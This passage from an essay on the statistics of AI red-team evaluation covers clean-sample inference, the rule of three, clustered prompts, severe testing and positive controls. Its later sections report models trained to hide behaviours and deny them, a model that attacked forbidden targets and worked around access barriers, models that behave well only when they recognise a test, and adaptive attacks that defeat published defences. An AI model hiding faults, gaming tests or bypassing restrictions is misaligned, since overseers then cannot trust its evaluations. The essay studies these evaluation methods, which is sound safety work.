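For a model with a 4% failure rate, a sample matches if it contains one, two or three failures, since these give rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. About 73% of samples do. For a model that never fails, every sample matches. So before seeing the results, we can reasonably be about 73% confident that a given sample matches.

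A model with a 4% failure rate has a 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, chance of getting through 50 prompts without a failure. About 1,286 of the 9,900 such models will therefore produce clean samples, as will all 100 models that never fail. So about 93% of the 1,386 clean samples come from models that fail on 4% of prompts, and each of those samples has a failure rate four percentage points below its model's. The tester began 73% confident that the sample matched, but after seeing a clean sample should be 93% confident that it doesn't, even though the sample was fairly drawn.

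Williams's defenders can fairly say that fifty prompts is a small sample, and that somebody who knows the prior odds has "further material information". Priors matter most when the failures in question are rare. A model with a 4% failure rate would get through 3,000 fairly drawn prompts without a failure about once in 10⁵³ attempts, so prior odds of 99 to 1 would hardly matter. But a model that fails on one prompt in ten thousand would pass the same test about 74% of the time, so a clean sample would do little to change anyone's mind about whether they had such a model.

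Besides Campbell's dartboard, another reply to Maher appears in Peden's *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends John Norton's view that facts about the particular subject, rather than general rules, justify each induction. Drawing on the philosopher Henry Kyburg, Peden argues that although any sampling method might favor unrepresentative samples, only justified beliefs about the method should count against the inference. Suppose you collect 20,000 grains of sand from a beach. If you know that your filter favors grains low in silicon, you should reason from what you know about the filter. If you know nothing about any filter, you should reason from the fact that nearly all sets of 20,000 grains match the beach. Peden thinks that reasoning this way is then mandatory, not merely permissible, though he assumes ordinary scientific background knowledge and doesn't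 claim to have answered Hume.

This rule is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the theory of probability behind Maher's objection, as Williamson (2022) explains in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*. Hans Reichenbach proposed that when we predict a single case, we should use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough in a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. If all you know about Cheesewright is that he is 21, you should give him a 17% chance of a cough. If you learn that he has tuberculosis, you should change this to 97%. If you learn instead that he doesn't have tuberculosis, and there are no separate figures for such people, you should still say 17%.

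Each of these answers seems sensible, but standard Bayesians can't accept all three, because they require all of a person's conditional beliefs to come from one prior distribution. Let *s* be the probability that Cheesewright has tuberculosis. Before you know whether he does, his chance of a cough has to be the weighted average of the two cases, 0.97*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*). This equals 0.17 only if *s* is zero, that is, if he certainly doesn't have tuberculosis. Williamson concludes that standard Bayesians can't rely on Reichenbach's rule, and defends a non-standard version of Bayesianism instead. A defender of Williams who answers Maher with such a rule therefore has to reject part of the theory Maher used, not just his choice of priors.

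### What follows for a red team

Someone who knows that a red team wrote the 3,000 prompts knows something about how the sample was chosen, unlike someone who has no idea how the dog was trained. Testers choose prompts they expect to make the model fail. Their choices therefore depend, through their guesses, on the property the developer wants to measure.

The critics would reject an inference from the testers' prompts to users' prompts because the testers' prompts weren't fairly drawn. Campbell and Franklin have to reject it too, since their default no longer applies once we know that a method favors certain results. Peden's rule also excludes it, because the rule gives what we know about a sampling method priority over any count of possible samples. The two sides disagree about what we may infer when we know nothing about how a sample was selected, but we know something about how this one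 was. A reader who knows how the testers chose their prompts therefore can't use the counting argument to be 90.7% confident that users' failure rate is within three points of the testers'.

Testers who look for failures aren't sampling fairly, but their sample may still not be misleading, and any error may make the model look worse rather than better. A birdwatcher who goes to the mountains because she has heard there are white ravens there isn't sampling fairly either, but if she sees only black ones, her bias may make the result more impressive. Testers can also unintentionally bias the sample in the model's favor. If they mostly reuse attacks that the developer has already trained the model to refuse, they are more like birdwatchers who return to a valley after somebody has removed its white ravens. Knowing that testers were looking for failures doesn't tell us which way their sample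 is biased.

We may be able to replace the default with knowledge of how the selection worked. Suppose we know that Peden's filter lets low-silicon grains through twice as easily as high-silicon ones, and half the grains in our sample are high in silicon. We can then work out that two thirds of the grains on the beach are high in silicon. A clean sample needs a different calculation, because doubling or halving zero still gives zero, but it would be useful to know how much more likely testers are than users to find a prompt that makes the model fail. In the running example, nobody has measured this. Even without that figure, Williamson's version of Reichenbach's rule doesn't let us fall back on the statistics for samples in general, because it applies only when we have no more pertinent information, and the fact that testers were hunting for failures is clearly pertinent.

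We would have to rely on experience to measure the testers' bias, and Brown would object that this uses induction to justify an induction. That is a serious problem for Williams, who wanted to answer Hume without assuming anything about the world. But it needn't stop a developer from measuring the bias by comparing the failures that testers found in earlier models with those that users found after release.

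## What zero failures in n fairly drawn prompts would show

Suppose a machine draws 3,000 prompts independently from the deployment distribution, *P*, with nobody searching for failures, and the model fails on none of them. This is the fair draw that Williams's critics asked for, so we can work out what to infer from a clean sample without settling their dispute with Campbell and Franklin. One common answer is that the sample puts an upper limit on the failure rate and supports no stronger claim.

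### The rule of three

A model that fails on a share *p* of prompts has a 1 − *p* chance of handling a randomly drawn prompt acceptably, and a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of handling *n* independent prompts acceptably. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To get an upper limit, we look for the failure rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

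Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series included a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies must use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

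For 3,000 clean prompts, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%, or nearly a million failures in a billion prompts. The general bound behind Williams and Stove's argument allowed 30 million. The developer would need about three million clean prompts to lower the limit to one in a million, rather than the 2.5 trillion required by the general bound.

The 95% confidence attached to this limit means that, whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of samples would give a limit that is too low. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, derive the same bound for the rate at which software wrongly flags human writing as machine-made. They point out that the 95% is neither a probability that the true rate lies below the limit nor a prediction that no errors will occur.

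Testers must also fix the sample size before seeing any results. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and its developer keeps drawing new samples of 3,000 until one is clean. Each sample has about a 5% chance of being clean, so the developer has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean sample in twenty attempts. A report that mentioned only that sample would be badly misleading.

A more familiar way to calculate error bars doesn't work here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard formula based on the normal curve, which for a failure rate *p* gives a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this standard error is zero when a model gets every question right. The formula would give a failure rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, after 3,000 prompts without a failure,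 or even after three.

Calculating the probability that the failure rate is below some figure requires a prior, as Maher insisted. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit is about 3/(*n* + 1), almost the same as before. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other supposedly neutral priors give quite different answers when no failures are observed. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, gives a limit of about 0.064% for 3,000 prompts with no failures.

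They would rather use what people already know. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. With a prior centered on the old agent's risk, the limit falls to 0.11%. A developer could likewise start from the failure rates of its earlier models, but it could also choose a prior that makes the new model look safer than it is. The rule of three ignores those earlier rates, but it gives the developer less room to skew the result.

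### How far a clean sample should change our minds

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift our belief from a model having some worrying failure rate toward it having half that rate. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, so she may have a professional interest in how developers test their models. However, her derivations are short enough to check by hand, and she doesn't claim they are mathematically new.

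The likelihood ratio for a result is its probability if the model is the worse one, divided by its probability if the model is the better one. We multiply our prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If the worse model fails at rate *p*, the likelihood ratio for a clean sample is:

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero failures in a sample of that size is 0.77 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. Somebody who began with even odds on the two rates should still give the higher one a 44% chance. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance falls to 7%. Zero failures in 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence about common failures and weak evidence about rare ones. With 3,000 prompts, the chance that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% falls from 50% to 18%.

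Kaur also calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate will pass, which she calls the false-certification probability. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a failure. With 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test sets she examined, the chance is 12.2%. The corresponding upper limits on the failure rate are 0.57% for 520 clean prompts and 0.14% for 2,100. The name "false certification" could mislead readers into taking 59.4% as the chance that a model which passed has this failure rate.

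The limits cover only failures that the scoring rule catches. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one widely used classifier missed 21 of 48 failures. If the developer's rule missed the same share, the limit for 3,000 clean prompts would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%.

### When one failure is stronger evidence than none

One failure among the 520 prompts would have been stronger evidence than none. The likelihood ratio would be the ratio for 519 clean prompts multiplied by two, because the worse model is twice as likely to fail on the remaining prompt. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this result would multiply the odds of the worse model by 1.54, whereas no failures would divide them by only 1.3.

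Kaur shows that zero failures and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the worse model's failure rate is about 0.69/*n*, which is one in 750 for 520 prompts and one in 4,300 for 3,000. Above this rate, zero failures is the stronger evidence. She offers this as a reply to people who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. At twice the crossing rate, a single failure favors neither model, and above that it favors the better one. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, we should expect about five failures in 520 prompts from the worse model and between two and three from the better one. One failure is below both figures but closer to the better model's, and it favors that model by nearly 7 to 1. Zero failures favor it by about 14 to 1, so the two results do not conflict here.

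A reproduced failure is also much stronger evidence than a clean sample on the separate question of whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all. Kaur notes that one reliable example nearly settles this, while a clean sample provides little evidence if the failures are rare.

### How many prompts each claim needs

Kaur uses these formulas to make a table of sample sizes. Each column gives a failure rate that worries the developer, and in the rows about belief, Kaur compares that rate with one half as large.

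| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated limit, at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the worse rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
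| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of clean prompts supports the first claim because the limit adjusts to the sample, though with ten prompts it would be 26%.

For failures as common as one in 100, a few hundred prompts are enough for most purposes, and seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299. A model that failed on 1% of prompts would produce a clean sample of 3,000, as in the running example, about once in twelve trillion attempts. A developer who had drawn those prompts fairly could be very confident that the model doesn't fail that often, which is worth knowing if earlier models did.

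It is harder to show that a new model is better than an old one. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

The right row depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Under Kaur's rule, the regulator should approve the release only if those odds have fallen to 1 in 100 or less, which means using the last row. That row requires 915 clean prompts if the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

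Kaur assumes that nobody can test more than 100,000 roughly independent prompts. Finding no failures in that many prompts can't halve the odds of a failure rarer than about 1 in 72,000, a rate that would still produce about 14,000 failures in a billion prompts. She argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about such failures instead of building larger benchmarks. Her limit is a guess about budgets, and automated testers may be able to exceed it. Testing ten million prompts would move the threshold to about 1 in 7.2 million.

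Engineers met this problem before language models existed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues cite earlier work on "ultra-high reliability", which found that some systems must be so reliable that showing it by failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long. For self-driving cars, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND estimate that they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same distance, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude in the RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence of safety. Testing a prompt costs far less than driving a mile, but a chatbot also gets many more prompts.

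### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations require independent prompts, but people who build test sets often write many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses to write a phishing email that poses as one bank, it will probably refuse when the tester changes the bank's name, so the second prompt adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in families of *m*, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same family, then:

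design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, because prompts in a family are then no more alike than any others. When ρ is 1, the whole family passes or fails together and counts as one prompt. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 3,000 by 3.4 leaves an effective sample of about 882, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.34%, or 3.4 million failures in a billion prompts.

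Kaur warns that this is a rough guide, because the design effect measures how much sample averages vary, not how often a sample contains no failures. She prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For 120 families of 25 with the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 0.20%. The design-effect correction therefore sets the limit too high in this case, but clustering still doubles the failure rate that the developer can't rule out.

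Correlations of this size occur in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited how readily Google's Gemini models flatter and agree with users, collecting 8,830 responses by putting the same 350 prompts to several models under several conditions. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, but raised it by only 10% on another.

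Safety tests vary just as much. In *FUSE* (2026), a check for near-duplicates reduced 200 harmful queries to 162 distinct ones, which would widen the error bars by only about 11%. *BioDisclose* (2026) has 480 prompts about biomedical dangers, but they are 20 versions each of 24 scenarios, so its main analysis uses 24 units. If the model failed on none of the 480 prompts, counting them separately would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. Counting by scenario would show only that no more than about 12% of scenarios have a version on which the model fails.

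AdvBench, the source of Kaur's figure of 520, is especially repetitive. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of its prompts on a scale where identical prompts score 1. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large set of school mathematics problems. The 0.57% limit on the failure rate after a clean run on AdvBench is therefore too low, even for requests of the kind it contains.

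### What a developer should report

A report of a clean result can state the result's limits in one sentence. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain English into a formal engineering language and succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate that applies only to the mixture of cases tested.

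Kaur asks for much more in her reporting template, which developers would complete separately for each kind of harm. The table groups the template's fields and fills them in for the developer whose red team found no failures in 3,000 prompts.

| What to report | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm, expected attacker and test procedure | Prompts written to cause failures; kind of harm and attacker not stated |
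| Unit of testing, number of units and number of failures | 3,000 prompts and no failures, if no prompt depended on an earlier response |
| Responses per prompt, correlation within families and effective sample size | One response each; the rest unknown |
| Upper limit, with and without an adjustment for clustering | 0.0998% without; about 0.20% for 120 families of 25 with ρ = 0.1 |
| Smallest difference the test should detect, chosen in advance, and the chance of detecting it | Not stated |
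| Strength of evidence required, given the costs of mistakes and the prior odds | Not stated |
| How often the procedure finds harm in unsafe and in acceptable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio | Not measured |
| Strongest claim the sample size supports | A model that failed on 1 in 1,000 such prompts would pass less than 5% of the time, if the prompts are independent |
| Similarity to users' prompts, consistency across rewordings and results on new types of attack | Not measured |
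| Whether failures may be too rare for any feasible test | Unknown |

Both limits in the table apply to prompts like the testers' own. The developer can't use them to draw conclusions about users' prompts without showing how the two sets of prompts are related.

In a preliminary review of nine reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between prompts. She thinks developers already have the data to complete the template. For instance, they can measure how often their procedure detects harm by running it on a positive control, a model they know has the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

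## The view that a failed search is stronger evidence than a random sample

The testers' prompts may differ from users' prompts in a way that helps the developer's case. Testers concentrate on the prompts they think most likely to cause failures, so the model ought to fail more often for them than for ordinary users. If it never failed for the testers, it should be even less likely to fail for users, so 3,000 red-team prompts without a failure should be stronger evidence than 3,000 random prompts without one.

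OpenAI reasons partly in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI expects much higher error rates on conversations in which users had reported factual errors than in ordinary use. But it makes this point to explain why some failures on a hard test needn't cause alarm, and doesn't claim that finding no failures would be conclusive.

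Animal-health researchers have taken the argument further. Switzerland tests cattle every year to show that the country is free of certain diseases, and Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011), in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, looked for a cheaper method. To have a 99% chance of detecting a cattle virus called IBR if 0.2% of farms had it, officials would need to test 2,259 randomly chosen farms. The researchers chose five risk factors, such as importing cattle, and asked experts how much each one raised the risk. They then designed a survey of 1,158 random farms and 83 high-risk ones. Each part has a 90% chance of detecting the disease, so both would miss it only 1% of the time. If the experts' estimates are right, testing the 83 high-risk farms is as informative as testing the 1,158 random ones.

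The researchers kept the random part of the survey in case the experts were wrong. Even if the risk factors were useless, the survey would still have a 90% chance of detecting the disease. This was sensible because they had little data to check the experts against. All three farms in a 2009 outbreak had at least one risk factor, but so do 60% of Swiss cattle farms, so three farms picked at random would all have at least one about 22% of the time.

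### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's general account of when a failed search is good evidence builds on Karl Popper's view that surviving serious attempts at refutation counts in a theory's favor. For Mayo (2004), a test that finds no error is a good indication that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it had it been there. Failing to find an umbrella after searching a small, bare room is good evidence that it isn't there, but failing to see one when you glance into a cluttered attic is much weaker evidence.

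Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires that the data agree with the claim and that there be a high probability that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. This probability is the severity of the test.

For prompts drawn at random from *P*, severity is easy to calculate. After 3,000 clean prompts, the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% has passed a severe test, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would have failed at least once 95% of the time. The same sample is not a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 0.01%, because a model with a 0.01% rate would have failed at least once only 26% of the time.

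No such formula exists for a red team's search, because neither the number of prompts nor the testers' effort determines how likely the search was to find a fault. Mayo points out that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough, although some readers of Popper have thought it was. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of automated searching on GPT-5.6 would be strong evidence only if that kind of search usually finds the faults in question.

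### When a limit for testers also holds for users

If the model fails at least as often under *Q* as under *P*, any upper limit on its failure rate under *Q* is also an upper limit under *P*. The 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean prompts then also applies to users' prompts, provided the testers drew their prompts independently from *Q*. If failures are less common under *Q*, we can't apply the limit to users' prompts unless we know how much less common they are.

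Suppose that familiar attacks make up 0.1% of the prompts users send, and that the model fails on 1% of these attacks and never on anything else. Testers who send 3,000 familiar attacks should see about 30 failures. A random sample of 3,000 user prompts would include about three attacks and, on average, 0.03 failures. About 97% of such samples would contain no failures, even if users were sending a billion prompts a day and seeing 10,000 failures.

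If the testers found no failures in this case, they could conclude that the model fails on less than 0.1% of familiar attacks. Since these attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, they would cause failures on fewer than one in a million of all prompts, or about a thousand a day. The developer would need about three million random prompts to get the same limit, so each of the testers' prompts provides as much evidence as a thousand random ones. But the limit holds only if the testers' attacks are as likely to work as the ones users send, and it covers all failures only if the model never fails on anything except familiar attacks.

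Suppose instead that the 0.1% of traffic on which the model fails consists of every prompt of one kind, which no tester tried. The testers will see no failures, even though users will see a million a day. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would contain about three of this kind and would reveal the fault 95% of the time, so in this case it is much better evidence than the search.

Kaur gives a general version of this counterexample. Let *A* be the set of prompts on which the model fails. Suppose a tester's prompt, drawn from *Q*, has a one-in-a-million chance of being in *A*, while a user's prompt, drawn from *P*, has a 99% chance. The testers' sample of 3,000 will then be clean 99.7% of the time, and the model will fail on 99% of users' prompts. Nobody expects a released model to behave like that, but arithmetic alone doesn't rule it out. Kaur concludes that a clean sample from *Q* puts no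 limit on the failure rate under *P* without a further assumption linking *Q* and *P*.

Software engineers have similarly debated whether to divide a program's inputs into groups and test some from each, or to test at random. According to *STADS* (2018), Hamlet and Taylor found that the two methods uncover very similar numbers of errors, while Weyuker and Jeng found that the grouping method's effectiveness depends on the failure rate in each group. Choosing tests deliberately therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage, but it helps when testers put more of their tests into the groups where the program fails most.

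The missing assumption can be fairly modest. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The standard calculation assumes that each type of emergency is as common in the tests as in operation. In the paper's example, the software passes 3,000 tests covering five types of emergency, but only six of the tests involve the rarest type. If the proportions in the tests are right, the 95% limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest type makes up 10.2% of emergencies instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 4%, because six clean tests can't rule out a 39% failure rate on that type, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%.

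More tests can solve this problem even if engineers are unsure how common each type is. If any type's share might be up to ten percentage points higher than expected, 300 extra tests of each type are enough to guarantee the original 0.1% limit. *Q* therefore doesn't have to match *P*, as long as the testers cover every type well enough.

The same reasoning limits how much untested kinds of prompts can add to the overall failure rate. If the developer knew that the kinds its testers had missed made up at most 0.1% of traffic, it would know that they added at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the model failed on every one of those prompts. Kaur's counterexample is so extreme because the prompts that testers miss make up nearly all of the traffic.

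A reactor's engineers have a list of the emergencies it must handle, but nobody has a comparable list for prompts. It is also unclear what counts as one kind of prompt, since two requests on the same subject can get very different responses. A developer may therefore believe its testers have covered every kind when they have missed differences that affect the response.

### Comparing unsafe models with acceptable ones

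We can ask how often a search finds faults in models that have them, instead of comparing prompts. Kaur calls the chance that a testing procedure finds harm in an unsafe model *q*₁, and the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable model *q*₀. An acceptable model may not be perfect, so a skilled tester might get something harmful out of it too.

An unsafe model gets through the procedure with a probability of 1 − *q*₁, and an acceptable one with a probability of 1 − *q*₀. The likelihood ratio for *n* independent runs that find nothing is therefore:

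[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. She calls the number of bits from one run the procedure's discrimination. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, the ratio for one run is 0.1/0.9, so the odds fall by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

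The table shows what someone who began with even odds could conclude from one run that finds nothing. The first three pairs of rates are Kaur's illustrations rather than measurements, and the last pair represents a weak search.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | The odds fall by a factor of | Bits | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 40% |
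| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 47% |

In the third row, the testers nearly always find harm, whatever model they test. When they find none, it is because they performed unusually badly, which is equally likely with either kind of model. A red team that reports breaking every model it has tested has therefore given only half of the necessary information. It must also show whether it is more likely to fail with one kind of model than the other.

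Mayo's account matches Kaur's on the third row but may differ on the second. In earlier work with Aris Spanos, Mayo says that data agree with a claim only if they are more probable when it is true than when it is false. With equal rates, the model's clean result doesn't meet this condition, so it doesn't support the claim that the model is acceptable. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, it does, though only just. An unsafe model would have failed the test 90% of the time, so Mayo's two requirements, read literally, give the claim that the model is acceptable a severity of 90%. Yet someone who started with even odds should still think there is a 40% chance that the model is unsafe. Mayo could reply that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would probably want both.

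Mayo also objects to comparing only two hypotheses when there are others. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is poor evidence that 90% of them are white, because it is hardly evidence against the figure being 30% or 60%. Similarly, "unsafe" covers many faults, and a search might be very good at finding one and useless for finding another. For a model whose only fault involves prompts that no tester would try, *q*₁ is no higher than *q*₀, so finding nothing is no evidence that the fault is absent. Kaur's formula still depends on how the testers' prompts relate to users' prompts, because that relation helps determine *q*₁.

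### Why a campaign counts as one trial

The *n* in this formula is the number of campaigns, since Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. If a tester starts with a mistaken idea about the model's weaknesses, every prompt in the campaign may miss for the same reason. A second trial starts without any information from the first and uses a different tester or, if the tester is automated, a different random seed.

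For 30 clean campaigns, the 95% upper limit is 9.5%. This limit applies to the share of such campaigns that would find a failure, not the share of prompts that fail. Someone who treated a hundred prompts from one campaign as a hundred trials, while keeping the rates of 0.9 and 0.1, would count 317 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favor.

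Even separate campaigns can share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model's fault is one that none of the available testers would think of. Every campaign would miss such a fault, however many the developer runs. If acceptable models never produce a harmful response, clean campaigns can't reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. Once the odds approach that limit, hiring testers with different backgrounds would be more useful than running more campaigns with the same testers.

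### Measuring the chance of finding a fault

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control. Without one, a search might have found nothing because it was a bad search. *SteerCheck* (2026) applies the same principle in reverse, to audits of methods that steer a model by altering its internal activity. Failing such an audit means little until someone has shown that a working method can pass.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that could serve as positive controls. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users, and trained it not to admit to the behavior. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue.

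The rates behind these averages vary widely. With ordinary conversation, the agent identified a behavior involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. If we generously assume that the agent never reports either fault in a model that lacks it, one attempt that found nothing would reduce the odds of the first fault by a factor of 16 and the odds of the second by a factor of less than 1.4. When the researchers gave the agent summaries of conversations from another automated auditor, it identified deference in 41 attempts but the animal-welfare behavior in only 37. A developer who used both methods would be less likely to miss either fault.

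The agent also found faults more easily in models that had learned them from written descriptions than in models that had learned them from examples. A developer who used only the easier models as positive controls would overestimate *q*₁. Nobody knows which kind of model better resembles one that has acquired a fault by accident. The experiment doesn't supply *q*₀ either, because the agent always ended with ten guesses at the fault and so never reported that a model was fine. Kaur considers *q*₀ harder to estimate, since testers would need a model they already knew to be acceptable. She suggests using an upper limit on *q*₀ instead, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence's strength.

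An older model with a known fault can serve as a rough positive control. In the test of unauthorized shortcuts that OpenAI cited when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the testers planted forbidden targets around very hard hacking exercises. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. If Astra had shared Sol's tendency, the chance of even ten independent attempts all being clean would have been about 1 in 3,200. This makes the test a severe one of whether Astra behaves like Sol in these exercises.

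However, the clean result is weak evidence about whether Astra respects restrictions elsewhere. OpenAI also tested how the models responded to barriers in office work, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, but someone generalizing from the hacking exercises would have expected a figure near zero for Astra. OpenAI cautions that the clean result covers only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

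Using Sol as a control also assumes that the test would work equally well on Astra. If a newer model is better at recognizing tests and behaves well only during them, *q*₁ for that model is lower than the older model's results suggest. Kaur warns that a clean result is then weaker evidence than her formula implies.

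## The view that a failure rate is the wrong measure against attackers who search

A developer could know exactly what share of prompts make its model fail and still not know whether an attacker would find one of them. An attacker needs only one working input, so the inputs that don't work matter only if they make the search too long or too expensive. Computer-security researchers therefore judge a defense by whether the strongest attackers can get past it. On this view, a failure rate is the wrong measure even if it comes from a perfectly representative sample.

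Low measured rates have misled researchers before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests, but attackers who adapted their methods to each defense got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

### A lock with 20 dials

Suppose a lock has 20 dials with 50 positions each, and only one of the 50²⁰ (about 10³⁴) combinations opens it. A tester who tries 3,000 combinations at random has about 3 chances in 10³¹ of opening the lock, so a clean sample is practically guaranteed.

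By the reasoning Williams and Stove defended, the tester can then correctly infer that since none of the sampled combinations opened the lock, almost none of the others would. Every possible sample of 3,000 comes within 0.04 percentage points of the true rate, including those that contain the opening combination.

Now suppose the lock has a defect that makes each dial click when it reaches the right position. An attacker can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there, and go on to the next. No dial takes more than 50 tries, so the lock opens within 20 × 50 = 1,000 tries, a third of the number the tester made. The lock's failure rate is still 1 in 10³⁴, but the attacker succeeds because the clicks provide feedback.

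Less informative feedback makes the search longer. The table shows what happens if the lock clicks only when every dial in a group is right.

| Dials in each group | Most tries an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 31 million |
| 5 | 1.25 billion |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 (no feedback until the lock opens) | 10³⁴ |

The failure rate is the same in every row, so it can't explain why one lock is easy to open and another impossible. A lock with a higher failure rate can even be harder to open. A silent lock that opens on one combination in a million has a failure rate 10²⁸ times as high as the clicking lock's, but a thief would need about a million random tries on average to open it, compared with at most a thousand for the clicking lock.

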